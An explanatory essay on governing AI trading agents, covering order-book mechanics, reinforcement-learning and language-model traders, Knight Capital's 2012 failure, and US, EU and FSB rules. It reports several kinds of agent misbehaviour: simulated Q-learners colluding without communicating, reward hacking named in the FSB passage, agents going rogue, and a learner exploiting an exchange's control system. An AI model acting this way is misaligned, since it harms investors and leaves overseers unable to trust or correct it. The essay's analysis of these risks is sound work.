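# Governing AI systems that trade and act in the same financial markets

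## How automated traders affect one another

In automated trading, software chooses and places its own orders to buy and sell financial assets. Much of it is market making, in which a trader continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. By the late 2000s, firms with very fast algorithms had taken over market making on most trading venues (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). Some newer programs learn their own strategies by trial and error, and others give prices and news to a language model and act on its reply. Exchanges also run software that can change the terms of trade for everyone else.

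All these programs trade in the same markets, so an order from one changes the prices the others act on. Goldstein argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that studying each program alone is therefore not enough, because a learning program adapts to its surroundings, which consist largely of other programs. Proposals for governing these interactions fall into four groups: relying on trading firms and existing rules, redesigning the market, building limits into the trading programs, and giving supervisors AI systems of their own.

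### One order in an order book

More than half of the world's financial markets use an order book to match buyers with sellers, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). An order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell an asset, with their prices and sizes. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, the lowest offer to sell is the best ask, and the difference between them is the spread. An order that is matched immediately is called a market order, while one that stays in the book until it is matched is called a limit order and can usually be cancelled by its owner.

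In an example from Gould and colleagues, the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $1.53. Buyers are waiting for two lots at $1.50 (a lot is the smallest amount the exchange will trade), one at $1.49 and more than one at $1.48. A trading agent, meaning any program that chooses and places orders itself, sends an order to sell four lots immediately at any price down to $1.47. The exchange fills the best bids first, so two lots sell at $1.50, one at $1.49 and one at $1.48. The seller gets an average of $1.4925 per unit, although the best bid was $1.50 when the order went in. The best bid is now $1.48, and the spread has widened from three cents to five.

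Different orders arriving at the same starting book have quite different effects:

| Arriving order | Best bid | Best ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $1.50 | $1.53 | $0.03 |
| Buy 3 lots, paying at most $1.48 | $1.50 | $1.53 | $0.03 |
| Buy 3 lots, paying at most $1.51 | $1.51 | $1.53 | $0.02 |
| Buy 3 lots, paying at most $1.55 | $1.50 | $1.54 | $0.04 |
| Buy 5 lots, paying at most $1.55 | $1.50 | $1.55 | $0.05 |
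| Sell 4 lots, accepting $1.47 or more | $1.48 | $1.53 | $0.05 |

How far an order moves the price depends on liquidity, which is how much can trade quickly without moving the price far. Following the economist Albert Kyle, Gould and colleagues divide liquidity into three parts: the cost of opening and closing a position over a short period, the size of order needed to shift the price, and the speed at which the price recovers from a shock that carried no information. An order book can be good on one of these and poor on another. If the spread is one cent but only two lots are available at the best price, a small trader can trade cheaply, but a large order will use up those lots and fill the rest at worse prices.

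The four-lot sale may have had nothing to do with the asset's prospects. Perhaps the owner needed cash. But the other agents see only the changed order book and respond to it. The market maker whose bid was filled now holds more of the asset and has to allow for the chance that the seller knew something, so it lowers its bids or widens its spread. A program instructed to sell after a two-cent fall sells. Other programs track the length of the queues on each side, which carries information about the next price move, as the title of *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015) suggests. These programs have a reason to sell too, because the queue at $1.50 is gone and the sellers' queue is intact. If the original seller has more to sell, it then faces a lower price that its first sale helped cause.

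The distance an order moves the price is its price impact. Large investors reduce it by splitting an order into many small ones, and studies of shares, futures and currencies have found a fairly stable pattern in what the whole series does to the price. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, give it as

I(Q) = σ × Y × (Q / V)^β, with β close to 0.5,

where Q is the total size of the order, V the day's trading volume, σ the asset's daily volatility and Y a constant that empirical studies put near 0.5. For a share with daily volatility of 2%, an order equal to 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.1%. An order four times as large moves it by about 0.2%, so impact grows with the square root of size.

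Part of that movement is mechanical, because the order uses up offers in the book, and the rest comes from other participants reacting. Historical data cannot separate the two, since nobody can rerun a trading day without the order. Nigmatulin and colleagues separated them in simulation. They trained five neural networks to generate realistic streams of orders for five US shares and injected a series of 100 small orders into each stream. They then repeated the series but hid the injected orders from the network, so that the orders still used up offers but the network could not react to them. The hidden orders moved the price only about a tenth as far. This suggests that traders affect one another mainly through their reactions rather than by using up offers, though the reacting traders were themselves simulated. The model was also clearly wrong in one respect, because real prices reverse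 about a third of the movement fairly soon after a large order ends, while the simulated prices did not reverse at all.

### A market with two traders

A much smaller market makes the interaction easy to calculate. Two trading agents know that an asset is worth 12 more than its current price. Each unit that either of them buys raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price. If one buys x units and the other buys y, the profit on each unit is 12 − x − y, and the first agent earns

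x(12 − x − y).

For any given y, this is largest where its slope with respect to x is zero: 12 − 2x − y = 0, or x = (12 − y)/2. An agent alone in the market (y = 0) therefore buys 6 and earns 36. If both agents buy 6, they push the price up by the full 12 and neither earns anything. An agent that expects the other to buy 6 again does best to cut its order to 3. If both cut to 3, each would do better with 4.5. If both then buy 4.5, the best order becomes 3.75, and after that 4.125. The adjustments keep shrinking, and the orders settle at 4.

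At that point neither agent can gain by changing only its own order. If the other agent buys 4, an order of 4 earns 16, while an order of 3 or 5 earns 15. In this competitive outcome, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, each agent buys 4, the price rises by 8, and each earns 4 × (12 − 8) = 16. The money comes from the sellers, who sold eight units for 4 less than each was worth.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, give the general formula for each trader's competitive order. If I traders know the asset's worth and the price moves by λ for each unit traded, the order is the gap between the asset's worth and its starting price, divided by (I + 1)λ. With two traders, a gap of 12 and a λ of 1, each buys 4. More competition lowers profits and makes the price more accurate. With five traders, each buys 2 and earns only 4, and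 the price ends up 2 short of the asset's worth.

The small market is heavily simplified. Its price impact is linear, whereas price impact measured in real markets is nonlinear. Each agent can also work out from the price exactly what the other bought. The research models behind it include other people who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) describes the standard version, published by Kyle in 1985, in which a market maker sees only the total of all orders, including random ones, and sets the price from that total. An agent in such a market cannot be sure whether a high price came from a rival's aggressive buying or from random orders.

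### Rules, learning and language models

A rule-based algorithm follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as "Buy 4 whenever the asset is underpriced by 12." It can be fast and elaborate, but its strategy changes only when somebody rewrites it.

A reinforcement-learning agent begins without a strategy. It tries actions and comes to favour those that earned more. Most of the market experiments use a simple form called Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with a row for each state it can observe (the last price, say) and a column for each action it can take (how many units to buy). The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each trade the agent updates the one entry it used:

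new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + ρ × highest Q in the next state].

Suppose an agent in the two-trader market has long bought 4 and earned 16 per period. With ρ at 0.95, the entry for that action settles at 320, because 16 + 0.95 × 320 = 320. Then the other agent buys only 3 in one period, and the same order earns 20. If the next state is also worth 320, the bracket is 20 + 0.95 × 320 = 324. With α at 0.01, the new entry is 0.99 × 320 + 0.01 × 324 = 320.04.

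The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the agent gives its newest experience. Dou and colleagues call it the forgetting rate because that weight is taken from earlier experience. At 0.01, the value they used, an experience loses half its influence after about 69 further updates of the same entry. A higher rate lets the agent adapt to a changing market more quickly, but a few unlucky trades can then make it underestimate a good action.

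The discount factor ρ makes later profit count for less. When ρ is 0.95, profit 14 periods away counts about half as much as profit today. If ρ were zero, the agent would ignore future profit and could not learn that an aggressive order now provokes a costly response later.

To keep the entries in its table accurate, the agent sometimes explores by picking an action at random instead of the one with the highest entry. The probability of exploring falls over time. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, random exploration alone tried each action about 1.3 million times on average, and the agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade per second, the longest run would take nearly 1,600 years, so an agent of this kind would have to do most of its learning in a simulator. Nigmatulin and colleagues warn that if a simulator gets price impact wrong, the agent learns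 a strategy that is optimal in the simulator but performs badly in the market.

The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best strategy assumes that the rules linking actions to results stay fixed. That assumption fails when several agents learn at once, because the best action against a rival can change as the rival learns. Dou and colleagues note that no general theorem covers their setting, so they and others study it with simulations.

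A language-model agent gets its information as text and replies with an order. In an experiment in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), each agent's prompt contained an investment mandate (such as capital preservation), the agent's cash and shares, the recent price, the best bid and ask, and the current news. The model returned an action, a price, a quantity and a short reason. It could also choose to do nothing.

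The other kinds of agent mostly cannot be influenced through that text. Li and Bandyopadhyay put 15 agents in each market, five from each of three small open models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral), and varied only how a company's layoffs were presented. When the announcement came with explanatory text, the Mistral agents traded at 75% of their opportunities, up from 14%, while the other two families traded somewhat less. Across all the markets, the agents' orders went from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells. Larger models may well be steadier, but a firm or supervisor would need to know more than which models are in the market to predict which of them will trade on a given piece of news.

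These kinds overlap. Tran and Yu, for example, took small language models and trained them further by reinforcement learning. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts systems by independence: a classical program executes fixed rules, a generative one answers a prompt with a forecast or a report, and an agentic one monitors the market and continuously adapts its strategy towards goals that people have set. The practical difference for governance is what a supervisor can inspect beforehand. A supervisor can read a rule-based algorithm's strategy in its code, but a learning agent's strategy depends partly on which opponents it trained against, and a language model's depends partly on the text it is given that day.

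### Agents that control the market

A market-control agent is software that an exchange or public authority can use to change trading conditions. It might pause trading after a sharp fall in prices, cancel a firm's orders, change how long orders must wait, or supply funds when lenders withdraw. Most of these controls follow fixed rules, but at least one exchange has used reinforcement learning.

The US exchange Nasdaq offers an order type for patient investors that trades at the midpoint between the best bid and ask after a short compulsory wait. The wait protects them from faster traders who can see that the price is about to move. It was half a second in 2018, and Nasdaq cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020 after customers complained of missed trades. Nasdaq then proposed to let a learning system set the wait. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve such changes,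 published the details in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023). Every 30 seconds, for each stock, the system leaves the wait alone or moves it up or down by a quarter or half a millisecond, within a normal range of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds. If quotes become extremely unstable, an override lengthens the wait to 12 milliseconds for three-quarters of a second. Nasdaq (2023) announced in September that the SEC had approved the system.

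Nasdaq's developers rewarded the model when more of the waiting orders found a match, and when prices moved less against investors just after they traded. In simulation, the first measure improved by 20.3% and the second by 11.4% compared with the fixed 10-millisecond wait. A trading agent's reward is its own profit, as in x(12 − x − y), whereas this system's reward depends on how other people's trades turn out. Nasdaq still has a commercial interest in those trades, since completing more of them is good for its business. The two goals also conflict, because a longer wait protects investors but reduces the number of their orders that are matched, so somebody has to choose the balance.

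A control agent is also part of the market it controls. Nasdaq's system draws on 142 categories of data, and the wait tends to lengthen when more participants place sell orders of this type. Traders' actions therefore change the control, which in turn affects what they do next. A learning trader could in principle discover that pattern and use it.

### Where interaction goes wrong

Shocks are amplified through the kind of chain reaction that followed the four-lot sale. A sale lowers the price, which triggers other sales, and market makers protect themselves by pulling their offers, so each further sale moves the price more than the last. Fast traders amplified the US "flash crash" of May 2010 in roughly this way, though according to Aldridge they did not start it. The danger grows if many agents respond alike, which is known as herding. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Trading*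 that language-model traders varied less in strategy than human traders in a classic laboratory market. But the models did not reliably produce the large bubbles that people produce there, so similarity does not always lead to instability.

Algorithmic collusion occurs when agents hold back against one another, with or without an agreement, and so earn more than competition would allow. In the two-trader market, both agents would earn more than 16 if each bought a little less than 4, and the sellers would get a lower price. But each agent would have a reason to buy more while the other held back, so economists long assumed that such restraint needs some communication. Dou and colleagues report that simulated Q-learners develop it without communicating. Tran and Yu object that high profits alone don't show collusion, because an agent may trade cautiously whatever its rival does. They count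 restraint as collusion only if an agent that abandons it meets a response that makes doing so unprofitable.

Exploitation is one agent profiting from another's weakness. When news changes the value of an asset, every standing offer is briefly out of date, and the fastest agent can trade against it before its owner cancels it. Traders call this sniping. Market makers widen their spreads to cover the losses, so ordinary investors pay for part of them. An agent that can predict how others will respond to a price may also move the price to provoke them. This is a form of manipulation, which means trading or placing orders to mislead others or move a price for gain.

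### Success and domination

Every profitable trade in the small market costs some seller money, so a loss alone does not show that something has gone wrong. The first agent to work out the asset's value buys 6 units, earns 36, and moves the price halfway to that value. This is the ordinary success of a better trader, and competition reduces the profit because others can do the same research. Each agent earns 16 when two have done it and 4 when five have.

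Domination means that one agent persistently gains at others' expense, or dictates outcomes, through speed, size, information or skill at predicting what the others will do. "Persistently" means that the losing agents have had time to adapt and still lose, because they can't match the other's speed or size or because it predicts whatever they try. A sniper that takes a market maker's outdated offers day after day gains at the market maker's expense, because it gives nothing in return. A market maker may also earn its spread every day for years, but its customers get an immediate trade in return, and a rival can undercut it if the spread is too wide.

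Domination can be hard to judge. When a firm earns steady profits after spending heavily on faster connections, whether those profits count as domination depends on how realistically its rivals could do the same. Domination also includes dictating outcomes, which an agent large enough to set the price by itself can do even in a week when it loses money. A market-control agent has this power by design, so the questions are who granted it and who can take it back.

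## The case for relying on firms and existing rules

The simplest way to govern trading agents is to hold each firm responsible for the ones it deploys. The firm chose the agent, keeps its profits, has its code and logs, and can shut it down. On this view, a bank whose agent floods the market with mistaken orders is as responsible as it would be if an employee had sent them, and it cannot defend itself by saying that the model made the decision.

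Supporters also want rules that do not depend on the technology. A mistaken order for five million shares does the same damage whether a person typed it, a fixed rule produced it or a language model chose it. A limit on order size stops it in every case, and nobody has to understand the model's reasoning. Rules written for one kind of AI would become outdated quickly and lead to disputes about which programs they cover.

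Another argument is that it is too early for special rules. Few firms let the newer AI systems trade without supervision, so anyone writing such rules today would have to rely mostly on simulations, whose markets are much simpler than real ones. Waiting would do little harm if existing controls already cover these systems.

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies it to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their access. If a hedge fund's agent trades through a broker, its orders therefore have to pass the broker's checks. With a narrow exception, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of those checks, so the fund cannot loosen them. The rule was still in force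 in 2025, when the SEC asked to extend the approval for the rule's paperwork requirements.

Rule 15c3-5 contains no numerical limits. Each firm sets its own, and they must be "reasonably designed" to keep out mistaken orders and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a set amount of credit or capital. Suppose a firm allows orders of up to 5,000 shares at prices within 5% of the market, and caps its total exposure at $5 million. Its agent tries to buy 3,000 shares at $50 each when the best ask is $49.90. The firm's system might check the order like this:

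1. Price: $50 is only 0.2% above the best ask, so the order passes. An order at $500, perhaps from a misplaced decimal point, would stop here.
2. Size: 3,000 shares is below the limit of 5,000.
3. Repetition: the system counts similar orders over the last few seconds, in case the agent is stuck in a loop. It finds none.
4. Capital: the firm already holds shares worth $4.6 million and has unfilled orders for another $300,000. The new order would add $150,000 and take the total to $5.05 million, so the system rejects it.

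The capital check has to include unfilled orders, because a system that counted only completed trades would calculate $4.75 million and accept the order. Brokers do the same calculation for each customer, using a credit limit.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human intervention. This definition covers both fixed rules and language models. A technical standard called RTS 6 sets out the detailed requirements and is more specific than the US rule. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the trading system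 must shut down until a designated employee turns it back on.

### Testing, monitoring and the kill switch

RTS 6 also requires the firm to test an agent away from the live market before releasing it. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release and any substantial update. The firm then releases the agent under preset limits, for example on the number of assets it may trade. Staff monitor it in real time while it trades, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unfilled orders at every venue.

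The US rule relies more on internal accountability. The firm must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The rule does not mention a kill switch.

Learning agents fit some of these requirements badly. The duty to authorise a "substantial update" suits software that comes in versions, but a Q-learning agent changes one entry in its table after every trade. No single change is substantial, but a million of them may add up to a different strategy. A firm can avoid the problem by freezing the agent before release and treating any retraining as an update, though the agent then can't adapt to the market between updates.

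Testing is also less informative for language models. A firm that had tested the Mistral agents in Li and Bandyopadhyay's experiment only on bare announcements would have had a poor idea of how they would react to explanatory text. Its limits on order size and capital would still have worked, however, which is why supporters of this approach favor putting the controls on orders.

### Knight Capital

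In 2012 Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The router followed fixed rules and used no AI in the modern sense. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

The trouble began with an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop.

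In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The code was meant for eight servers. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

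From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 automated emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

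Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Stopping the orders took about 45 minutes.

By then Knight had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. It had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other traders were also affected. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

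The SEC found gaps at nearly every stage:

- The router had no check that compared the orders going out with the orders coming in.
- Knight had a price limit of 9.5% from the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 had.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. Nothing connected that limit to the router, and the final positions were more than 3,000 times as large.
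- The risk screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but could not quickly tell where they came from.
- Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC called the violations "willful", although nobody at Knight had wanted the trades. In US securities law, a violation is willful if the firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know it was breaking a rule. This supports the case for relying on firms, because a regulator can punish missing safeguards without examining a program's intent, whereas having to prove intent is a serious obstacle in some other cases.

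Knight's failure also shows that ordinary controls can be simple and effective. The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation could have prevented it. The EU's later requirement for a throttle on repeated trades targets the same kind of runaway loop.

But Knight had already been subject to the market access rule for about a year. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they met the rule. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders. In March 2012, its chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

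Supporters of firm responsibility expect firms to be careful because mistakes cost them money. Knight's trading loss was almost 40 times its fine, so the firm clearly had this incentive, but it did not find a fault that had been on its servers for seven years.

### How much AI agents trade now

Programs have traded without human approval of each order for many years, as Knight's did. Firms still rarely let a newer AI system decide what to trade and act on the decision by itself. Lyudvig (2026) reports in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of the firms in a recent survey had generative AI in production, but that its autonomy was still limited. That figure covers much besides trading, since financial firms also use AI to summarise documents, help with coding and answer customers.

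In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders similarly describe agentic trading as a distant prospect. They mention the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing that they are hard to replace, but they should at least know what their own desks are using.

Older kinds of machine learning are much more common. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, reports in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that large asset managers and firms that trade by mathematical strategy adopted machine learning early, and that current uses of AI include high-frequency trading. Banks remain more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, partly because they find it hard to explain what the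 models do.

Crypto markets may be moving faster. Bots already trade on crypto exchanges, and in *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain data company Nansen, predicts that trading through agents will be "the norm" by 2028. His company works in this market, so his forecast is not neutral. Still, the US market access rule does not apply to trading in crypto assets that are not securities. Agents could become common first where existing controls are weakest.

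*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) forecasts "bounded autonomy" in mainstream markets in the near term. Agents would advise people, monitor markets and carry out trades within tight limits, under human supervision. The forecast is theoretical rather than measured, but it fits the rest of the evidence. None of that evidence measures the share of trading that AI agents do by themselves. The claim that such autonomous trading is rare is probably right for now, but it could go out of date quickly.

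### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The FSB's report, published for consultation on 10 June 2026, is the closest thing to an international statement of the firm-centred approach. It sets out 12 practices for financial institutions. Four concern governance, such as giving named people responsibility for AI. Six cover the use of an AI system, from selection and testing to monitoring and human oversight. The last two deal with cyber risks and outside suppliers.

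The FSB's practices are voluntary. The FSB (2026) announced them as a "toolkit" and said they were not meant to create an international standard or to address the recent risks from frontier AI models, though some would help with those risks. It describes its general approach as technology-neutral and asks for stronger safeguards where a firm is larger, more connected, or uses AI for something important. It also asked respondents whether it had found the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents.

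Although the consultation report is voluntary, it describes serious risks from agents. In passages quoted in PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026), the FSB warned that the risks "can materialise at great speed" and that people may find it difficult or impossible to reverse an agent's actions. An agent may also pursue the wrong goal, for instance through reward hacking, which means scoring well on its measure of success without doing what its developers wanted.

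The FSB suggests, among other things, adapting human-resources controls and treating agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison fits the idea that a firm is responsible for its agents as it is for its staff, but it works less well for supervision. A manager can usually stop an employee after a few bad trades, whereas Knight's router made nearly 90,000 trades a minute while people were trying to work out what was wrong. Human oversight of a fast agent therefore has to consist mostly of limits set beforehand.

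The FSB's final report, published in mid-October, still has 12 practices (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). Even voluntary guidance can have some force. The law firm Skadden expected the draft practices to influence supervisors and advised firms to compare their own arrangements with them (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

### What firm-by-firm checks miss

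Knight made trades it did not want, and a better check would have caught them. The main objection to relying on firms is that agents can cause harm together through orders that each firm wants.

Suppose 20 firms each let an agent sell up to 5,000 shares at a time, and buyers are willing to take 40,000 shares within 2% of the current price. If a fall in the price leads one agent to sell, buyers can easily absorb its 5,000 shares. If it leads all 20 to sell, they offer 100,000 shares, and 60,000 of those will sell for more than 2% below the current price or not at all, even though every order passed its firm's checks. Scaling the safeguards to the size of the firm, as the FSB recommends, doesn't help here, because 20 small firms with similar agents can move the price as much as one large firm.

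The checks are even less useful against collusion. In the two-trader market described earlier, if both agents buy 3 units instead of 4, each earns 18 instead of 16. A limit on order size would not catch this, because it only blocks large orders and the agents are colluding by placing smaller ones.

Controls that protect one firm can harm others. A market maker sensibly withdraws its offers when it reaches its loss limit, but when several do so at once, the fall in prices may push more firms to their limits.

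MiFID II already requires firms to prevent their systems from contributing to a disorderly market, and RTS 6 requires them to test for this. But a firm cannot test its agent against its rivals' agents, because their code is secret. It has to use past data or a simulated market, and neither shows how rivals' agents would respond to its own. Gong argues that AI's effect on the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them, but a single firm cannot see most of this.

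A defender of the current system can reply that someone other than the firms should handle these joint effects. Exchanges can halt trading across the market, and supervisors can compare data from many firms. That is a fair reply, but a defender who makes it concedes that responsible firms are not enough.

### The "wait-and-see" dispute in Britain

British politicians and officials have argued over how long supervisors can watch before acting. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. The journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall said the Bank would monitor adoption, look for unexpected risks and "respond if needed". If it found a problem, it would usually speak first to the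 firms involved and then to regulators.

The Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank rejected this in a letter the committee published in April 2026. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, has her own doubts about current frameworks, but she wrote that the Bank was running scenarios and simulations, which would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off. The Bank was also working with other countries' authorities to understand how AI agents might affect trading.

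The Bank can reasonably argue that it is doing more than waiting. A check on a single firm would miss herding, and simulations are one of the few ways to study it before it happens. But simulations do not restrain anyone, and the Bank's letter, as Bruce describes it, announced tests, not new limits on trading agents. The Financial Policy Committee had concluded on 1 April that firms were not yet using agents and other advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system. It added that the risks could rise rapidly as adoption grew, which would leave supervisors little time to write rules after the first warning signs.

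The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit but said she could not understand the Treasury's delay. UK regulators have had rules ready for "critical third parties", the outside suppliers on which much of the financial system depends, but by April 2026 the powers were still unused. The Treasury would not commit to bringing the major AI and cloud companies under them before the end of the year. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, told the committee that the government expected to make its first decisions on which companies to include during 2026. The delay matters for trading agents because many firms may build theirs on the same supplier's model. A change to that model could alter all the agents at once, and no firm could prevent this by limiting its own agent's orders.

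## The case for redesigning the market

A change in the trading rules applies to every agent in the market at once, unlike a firm's internal limits. Supporters of redesign argue that agents exploit whatever the rules make profitable. If an exchange gives the best trades to whoever's message arrives first, firms will build faster agents, and a learning agent may discover the advantage of speed by trial and error. Supporters conclude that changing the rules should work better than policing each agent.

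### Sniping in a continuous market

The best-known proposal comes from *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015), which traces the race for speed to two features of the ordinary order book. The exchange accepts orders at any instant and processes them one at a time in order of arrival. Together these features let a trader profit from news that everybody sees at the same moment.

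Suppose five equally fast firms follow a share worth $10.00. One of them has posted an offer to sell 100 shares at $10.01. News then raises the share's value to $10.11, and all five firms react immediately. The firm that posted the offer tries to cancel it, and the other four try to buy. Their messages arrive almost together, but the exchange has to process one first, and each is equally likely to be that one.

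The cancellation comes first one time in five. In the other four cases, a rival pays $10.01 for shares worth $10.11, and the posting firm loses 10 cents a share, or $10 in total. Its expected loss is 4/5 × $10 = $8. Each rival wins one time in five, so each expects to gain $2.

The posting firm wasn't slow, and a faster connection would help it only until its rivals bought one too. The odds would then return to four in five, and every firm would have higher costs.

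Investors pay for this. When an ordinary investor buys the 100 shares at $10.01, the posting firm earns $1, so it needs eight such sales per jump to cover its expected loss. Even then it would only break even, while a sniper expects to make $2. Posting is as attractive as sniping only if the firm earns $10 from investors per jump, the full value of the prize the firms are racing for, through ten sales or a wider spread.

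### How a batch auction changes the contest

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange gathers orders over a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at the one price that balances buying and selling, regardless of which orders arrived first within the interval.

If the share's value jumps 40 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond interval, the firm that posted a quote has another 60 milliseconds to cancel it. Rivals' orders may reach the exchange before the cancellation, but nothing trades until the interval ends.

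Suppose the firm's system has failed and its old offer stays in. Four rivals want 100 shares each, but only 100 are for sale. A bid of $10.01 loses to a bid of $10.02, and the bidding continues until the shares cost about what they are worth. If the final price is $10.10, the firm receives $9 more than a sniper would have paid it. Because the rivals have to compete on price, most of the gain goes to the seller.

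Speed still matters at the end of an interval. A firm that is 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than the others can act alone on news that breaks in one 10-microsecond window. A tenth of a second contains 10,000 such windows, so the advantage would rarely be worth much. Two equally fast firms would also have to outbid each other to trade on the news.

In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argued that batching would make markets more stable. They expected market makers to offer larger quantities, which would make small flash crashes less likely. They added that the design of continuous markets implicitly relies on computers being infinitely fast, whereas an auction gives real computers time to finish processing.

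### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data cannot show how common these races are, because a failed attempt to buy or cancel leaves no trace in the order book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the exchange's message records, which include the failed attempts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get these records from the London Stock Exchange. They cover 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest UK shares, over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

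The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock, price and side of the order book at practically the same time, and some succeeded while others failed. An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares.

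The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth of races looked unprofitable one second later, but six firms won 82% of them. These firms took about 80% of the standing offers that traded in races and posted only 42% of them, so the rest of the market lost to them on balance. This is close to domination through speed, since slower participants can't avoid the loss by choosing better prices.

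Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 0.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races, or roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. The researchers point out that households saving for retirement need not worry about this. It matters more to large investors, because the cost of liquidity, meaning the whole cost of trading immediately, was only about 3 basis points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the paper's best-known result, that a market design without these races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%.

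The 17% figure comes from a model and has not been observed on an exchange that switched to auctions. The annual totals, about £60 million in the UK and $5 billion in the world's share markets, are large extrapolations from nine weeks of data from one exchange. The global figure ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages had to be to count as a race. Budish also co-wrote both the proposal and the study that supports it. The evidence that races were frequent and concentrated in a few firms is much stronger than the global estimate, because it comes directly from the messages.

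### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to some or all messages. It is a smaller change than an auction, because the order book still runs continuously. Suppose an exchange delays new orders to buy at $10.01 by a millisecond but processes cancellations immediately. In the five-firm example, the posting firm then always cancels in time, and its expected loss falls from $8 to zero.

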